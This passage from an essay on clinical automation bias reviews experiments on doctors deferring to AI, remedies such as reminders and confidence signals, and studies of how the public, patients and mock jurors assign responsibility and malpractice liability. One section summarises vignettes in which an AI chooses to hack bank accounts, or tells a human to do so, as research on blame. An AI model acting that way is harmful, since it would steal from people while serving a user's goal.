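If this reconstruction is right, the doctors who got reminders were about as confident as the control group and were right more often. The equal-responsibility group would have been the most confident and the least accurate, which is easier to explain if those doctors felt that the AI had backed them up than if they had merely stopped paying attention. The raw data, which Liu and Wu offer on reasonable request, would settle how they computed the scores.

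### Recording a judgement first

All the doctors in Liu and Wu's experiment made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, including those in the groups that did badly. Making a diagnosis first therefore does not guarantee a good final decision. The experiment cannot show whether it helps, because none of the doctors saw the AI's diagnosis first.

Other research did vary whether clinicians saw the AI's suggestion before or after forming their own judgement. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. The researchers had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians. Physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

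This order is easy to arrange for a scan, because the hospital's software could hide the result until the emergency physician has entered "clot likely" or "clot unlikely", which takes a few seconds. It is much harder to arrange during a conversation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* evaluates a voice-based system that makes suggestions while the physician is still gathering information and forming hypotheses. A physician using it would have to pause the consultation to record a judgement she might not have formed yet.

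Having clinicians enter their opinion before they see the program's result also makes reminders like Liu and Wu's possible, because software needs both to detect a disagreement. In the lung-clot case, the physician would have entered "clot likely", the program would have reported "no clot", and she would have seen a reminder to check again before she discharged the man. But a clinician in a hurry may enter anything to get to the result, and no reminder appears if the clinician and the program make the same mistake.

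### Showing where the program may fail

The label "for decision support only" gives a clinician no information about the program's weaknesses. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a second trial that would give doctors this information, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the results. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked on six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors.

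Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families rated each recommendation, and their average rating determined the colour of the light. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

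This is better evidence than Liu and Wu's that a remedy can help against wrong advice, because the researchers planted the errors. The 7.6 points are about half of the 14 that doctors lost in the first trial, but the comparison is unreliable because the second trial used a newer model and different doctors, and its confidence interval is wide. The second trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it does not show which of them helped.

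A red light gives the clinician a specific reason to withhold deference, much like the conflicting authority in Lange's rule. But she may only be deferring to three other programs instead of one. If she rejects a recommendation because the light is red, software has still determined her decision. If the light is green and the patient is harmed, she can blame the light as easily as she could have blamed the system that cleared him. The three models might also share ChatGPT's mistake, in which case the signal would make bad advice seem more reliable.

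Explanations are a less promising remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A hospital might do better to make outputs easier to check. For example, if the lung-clot program marked the vessels it could not detect clearly, the physician could look at those herself or ask a radiologist about them, without having to question the whole reading.

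### Making clinicians answer for accuracy

Clinicians might check an algorithm's advice more carefully if they expected someone to ask about their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied this kind of accountability with a simulated flight task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). People who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Participants followed wrong advice partly because they believed that automated aids have better judgement, which is close to perceiving the aids as authorities.

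Reading that you are responsible for a decision is different from having to answer for it. Liu and Wu describe no review in which the doctors would have to defend their diagnoses, so the full-responsibility statement may have had no practical consequences for them. A doctor who knows that a colleague will review some of her cases on Friday has a reason to check her diagnoses again.

A hospital that wanted this effect could pick cases at random from those in which the clinician and the program disagreed, and ask the clinician to explain her decision whether she followed the program or overruled it. It should not review only the cases in which she overruled the program, since that would further discourage overruling. How much this would help clinicians in a busy department is uncertain, because the evidence comes from a flight simulation, where participants had no queue of patients to see.

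### Whether reminders wear off

The doctors in Liu and Wu's study saw the reminders over ten cases at most. A clinician might see them for years, and Liu and Wu acknowledge that alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore frequent warnings, could make the reminders less effective.

Most trials of algorithmic assistance cannot answer this question. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, 149 of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they use a system repeatedly. They separate several effects that a single average hides:

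- The immediate effect is the difference that assistance makes to someone who receives it for the first time.
- The habituation effect is the difference between someone who has had the assistance all along and someone who receives it for the first time at the same point.
- The global effect is the difference between always having had the assistance and never having had it, and it equals the sum of the other two.
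- The skilling effect is the difference between someone who has just lost the assistance and someone who never had it.

These definitions concern algorithmic advice, but they also apply to reminders. Suppose that after six months, clinicians seeing the reminder for the first time are right 12 percentage points more often than those who have never seen it. Clinicians who have had it from the start do 9 points worse than the first-time users. The reminder is then worth only 3 points in long-term use, although a ten-minute experiment would have suggested close to 12. The skilling effect would show whether clinicians had formed a habit of checking. If they stopped checking as soon as the reminders ended, the hospital would have to keep the reminders indefinitely.

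Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all of these by giving some people the assistance throughout, giving others none, and having further groups start or stop at staggered times. This design takes longer and needs more participants than a single session with four groups.

Reminding clinicians that the decision is theirs might also lead them to defer to the algorithm. In the worked example, the physician and the algorithm disagree in 26% of cases, and the algorithm is usually right. With a reminder at each disagreement, a physician who reads 20 scans in a shift would see about five. When she checked these cases, she would usually find that she had been wrong. After a few weeks, she might take the message about her responsibility as a sign to give in.

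The hospital could reduce this risk by asking her to record how sure she is and showing the reminder only when she is confident. On the assumptions used earlier, this would cut the reminders from 26% of cases to 7%, or one or two in a shift, and she would be right in about two thirds of those cases. This would work only if her confidence were well founded, which the hospital could check from the same records.

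## Whether patients and courts accept the algorithm as an excuse

If the family of the man with the lung clot complain or sue, the outcome will depend more on how responsible other people think the emergency physician is than on how responsible she feels. Researchers have studied this attributed responsibility mostly by giving members of the public short descriptions of a case that went wrong and asking who should be held responsible.

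### An AI adviser compared with a colleague

Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,653 people in Germany. Each participant read about Maria, whose physician examined an image of her breast for a tumour with advice from either an AI or a colleague. The researchers also varied whether the adviser reported a tumour, whether the advice was correct, and whether the physician followed it, which made 16 versions. Participants rated the moral responsibility of everyone involved from 0 (none) to 6 (full). These are the averages over all versions:

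| Who was rated | Advice from an AI | Advice from a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Treating physician | 5.22 | 5.02 |
| Adviser | 1.78 | 3.49 |
| Hospital management | 3.10 | 2.70 |
| The AI's developers, or the colleague's instructors | 2.63 | 1.86 |

Participants gave the physician slightly more responsibility when her adviser was an AI than when it was a colleague, so they did not treat the AI as a better excuse. She got about 75% of the points given to her and her adviser together when the adviser was an AI, and 59% when it was a colleague. Almost all of that difference comes from the AI's low rating. Her share can therefore rise while her own rating hardly changes, which was a possible explanation of the results from Nyilasy and colleagues' imagined bank.

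When the physician followed wrong advice from a colleague, participants held the colleague almost as responsible (4.66) as the physician (4.97). When an AI gave the same wrong advice, they held the AI less responsible (2.72) than its developers (3.56), but holding the developers responsible did little to reduce the physician's own responsibility. Participants held her about equally responsible whether she had followed the AI's wrong advice or overruled its correct advice.

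Krügel and colleagues conclude that people assign less responsibility to humans when an AI gives the advice. After a wrong diagnosis, the responsibility ratings for all the humans totaled 13.70 when an AI had advised the physician and 15.77 when a colleague had. The researchers worry that people in healthcare might then tolerate misdiagnoses more easily. But participants rated six people or groups in the colleague version and only five in the AI version, where a program replaced the colleague. The total was lower with the AI because it no longer included the colleague's rating, while the physician and the hospital management were each rated more responsible. The study also had no version in which the physician decided alone, so it cannot show whether receiving advice makes people hold her less responsible.

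In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients with prostate cancer in Belgium similarly placed responsibility consistently on physicians, and they found errors by an AI less acceptable than errors by a doctor. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it". Of the 51 patients surveyed, 28 were unwilling to use AI in their own care or unsure about it, and about half of those 28 were highly concerned about who would be responsible for errors.

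### Blame, duties and causes

People sometimes blame an AI about as much as a human. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, each with about 200 US residents, based on real Florida cases about whether to release a defendant on bail. In the first, an AI or a human judge advised the judge who made the decision. In the second, the AI or the human made the decision. Participants rated the AI and human agents on eight kinds of responsibility. They blamed both to a similar degree, and saw both as similarly responsible for causing the outcome and for compensating people harmed by it.

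Participants gave the humans higher ratings for future duties, such as protecting defendants' rights or preventing further offences. They thought humans had more of the authority and skill these tasks require. Patients might likewise blame a program for missing a clot and still expect a doctor, not the program, to prevent another such mistake.

The similar blame may be consistent with the German results, because blame and liability got the lowest ratings of all eight kinds, which left less room for a difference. The first experiment also asked participants to rate only the adviser and not the judge, who followed the advice in every description, so blame for the AI may not have reduced blame for her.

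Participants thought that an AI adviser should justify its advice almost as much as a human adviser should. The man's family may also want the program's reasons, which the physician cannot give. But displaying those reasons might not reduce the blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports later experiments in which simple explanations of an AI's decision did not change how much people blamed the AI, its developers or its users.

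Whom people blame for a harm may depend on whom they see as its cause. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this in five experiments about theft from bank accounts. When a user told an AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking, participants rated the AI at about 80 out of 100 as a cause and the user at 51. When the user had told it to hack, they rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62. Participants rated the user higher when more of the plan was the user's own.

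The physician's case is closer to another version, in which an AI told a human to hack the accounts and the human did it. Participants rated the human's blame at about 87 and the AI's at 57. This suggests that people will mainly blame the person who acts on an AI's output. However, anyone who hacks a bank knows that it is wrong, whereas the physician did not know that the man had a clot.

Carro and Lagnado also added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants then rated the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. If patients and jurors think this way, the physician would gain more by saying the maker had hidden the program's weakness than by saying the program had cleared the man.

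### Mock jurors and missed findings

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomised experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in malpractice suits against a radiologist. In one case the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Some participants heard nothing about AI, while others heard that an AI had found the abnormality or had missed it too. For the brain bleed, the results were:

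| What jurors heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

An AI that also missed the bleed gave the radiologist little protection. The drop from 56% to 50% could easily be due to chance, since each group had at most about 270 people. The radiologist's position was much worse when the AI found the bleed.

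Jurors were more lenient when they learned the program's error rate. Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it makes mistakes. That cannot explain the fall from 50% to about 33%, because the radiologist and the AI had agreed in that case. Perhaps jurors concluded that a bleed must be hard to see if a program that rarely misses one had missed it, or that relying on such a program was reasonable. Either way, evidence of the program's accuracy would help the defence.

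The emergency physician is in roughly the same position as the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. But she had suspected a clot before the program reported none, and a jury might judge her more harshly for dropping a correct suspicion than if she had never had one.

In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always rejected the flag. *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI. When the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, 52.9% sided with the patient, close to the 56.3% for a case without AI. The article says jurors penalised doctors who seemed to "rubber-stamp" the AI's finding, but these radiologists had disagreed with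 the AI. It is more likely that jurors thought a radiologist who had looked twice had been careful.

Hospitals might therefore protect clinicians in court, as well as improve their decisions, by having them record a judgement before they see the program's result. However, nobody yet knows whether a second reading helps when the AI has missed the abnormality (AJMC, 2026), as it did in the emergency physician's case.

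### Whether following advice looks reasonable

Other experiments tested treatment decisions and found that AI advice can work as a partial excuse. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual one of 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The woman was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the decision was one a reasonable physician could have made.

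Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new samples from the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. The average ratings are easiest to compare by the dose that the patient received:

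| Who judged | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against its advice | Unusual dose, as the AI advised | Unusual dose, against its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on this scale.)

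In every row, respondents judged the same dose with the same bad outcome more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Among Americans, the AI's recommendation raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose in 2020 but by only 0.42 in 2023, which was still a significant difference. In Germany, the difference was significant only for the unusual dose among physicians and only for the standard dose among the public.

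Tobia and colleagues had predicted that physicians would have a stronger incentive to follow AI as its use became more common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what is usual. The smaller effect in 2023 does not support this prediction, but the two studies recruited from different online panels and were only three years apart.

These results are compatible with the German survey about Maria, in which following an AI's wrong advice did not reduce the physician's responsibility. The studies measured different judgments, and someone can be fully responsible for a decision and still have decided reasonably.

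### Why a clinician might follow the algorithm whatever she believes

If a radiologist dismisses an abnormality that an AI correctly flagged, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the flag. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once lay people can see an abnormality that has been pointed out to them, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. This is partly hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Jurors know that this flag was correct, but they do not see the many false flags that the radiologist was right to reject.

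Suppose a radiologist disagrees with 1,000 flags for brain bleeds and is right about 990 of them. If she rejects them all, she misses ten bleeds. If all ten patients sued and juries decided as the mock jurors did, she would lose seven or eight cases. She could avoid this by confirming every flag. That would give 990 patients unnecessary tests or treatment, but few of them would sue over an extra scan. She therefore has a reason to confirm flags she is almost sure are false, whether or not she sees the program as an epistemic authority.

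The incentive is weaker when the clinician is confident that the advice would harm the patient. Tobia and colleagues point out that her legal risk depends both on how likely harm is and on how people will judge her if it occurs. Suppose a physician who follows some advice has a 20% chance of harming the patient and a 40% chance of losing the case if she does. If she rejects it, the chances are 5% and 70%. Her overall risk of losing a case is then 8% if she follows the advice and 3.5% if she rejects it, so she should reject it even if she cares only about her legal risk.

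Whether the AI flags a problem also matters. The mock jurors punished a radiologist for rejecting a flag, but gave little credit for agreeing with an AI that had found nothing. If the emergency physician had been thinking only about a possible trial, she would have had good reason to keep the man in and order another test. Fear of liability therefore better explains why a clinician would accept an alarm than why she would accept a result of "no clot".

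### The standard of care

According to Tacconelli and colleagues, a patient who sues for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the physician owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. A court decides whether she breached the duty by comparing what she did with the standard of care. Courts once tied this standard closely to customary practice, but they now ask more flexibly what a competent physician would have done in the same circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. In the United States, a jury usually decides after hearing experts from each side, while in Germany the opinion of the court's own expert is often decisive.

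The emergency physician clearly owed the man a duty of care, so the dispute would mainly be about whether she breached it. Her use of the program is relevant as one of the circumstances of her decision. If competent physicians routinely discharge patients like him based on such a result, she may have met the standard of care even though the result was wrong. If they would have called a radiologist because of his symptoms, she probably did not.

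Following an assistive system is generally not a complete defence, because the court asks whether the physician acted as a careful physician would, and a careful physician sometimes doubts a program. By the same reasoning, rejecting the program's advice does not automatically make her liable. If she fell short, the patient would still have to show that he would have been better off with proper care, for instance because earlier treatment would have stopped a clot from growing.

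Courts may need some time to work out what careful use of AI involves. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, which discusses practice in Romania, notes that it is hard to judge how far someone has departed from accepted standards when AI was part of the diagnosis. An expert can say what most radiologists do with an unclear scan, but there may be no settled practice yet for one that a program has labeled normal.

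### What the manufacturer may owe

The maker of the lung-clot program may also have to pay compensation, for example if it sold a defective program or failed to warn hospitals about a weakness it knew of. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, lists inadequate testing and validation as another possible ground for holding developers responsible, but adds that opacity makes it hard to establish what caused an error. The family would have to show that something was wrong with the program and that this led to the missed clot. A single wrong result does not prove a defect, since even a well-made program misses some clots.

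*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an article about the UK and Ireland, reported that courts may also be reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable. Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI's error and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

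### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is meant to prevent some of these errors. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable the people in charge to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of automation bias. A medical program counts as high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess it as a medical device before it goes on sale. A program for detecting lung clots would normally meet this condition.

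These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, and for AI in medical devices the new date is 2 August 2028.

Like the FDA's test for decision support, Article 14 concerns what clinicians can do more than what they actually do. The Pakistani trial suggests that awareness of the bias may not be enough to protect them from it. The article could also strengthen or weaken the physician's excuse, depending on whether anyone had told her that the program misses small clots.

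### Feeling relieved and being held to account

The military cadets reported feeling less responsible with an AI, and some trainee doctors described relief, but an AI's mistake did little to excuse a physician to the German public or the mock jurors. A clinician may therefore feel less responsible for a decision while patients and courts still hold her responsible for it. The evidence for this mismatch is indirect because different people judged different decisions. To test it directly, researchers could ask clinicians how responsible they feel for a particular decision and then ask patients or jurors to judge the same one.

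The relief could also leave the physician less able to defend herself. If she thinks of the discharge as the program's decision, she has little reason to write down why she thought it was safe. A court's expert may later find only "CT negative, discharged" in the record, with no sign that she had weighed the result against the chest pain.
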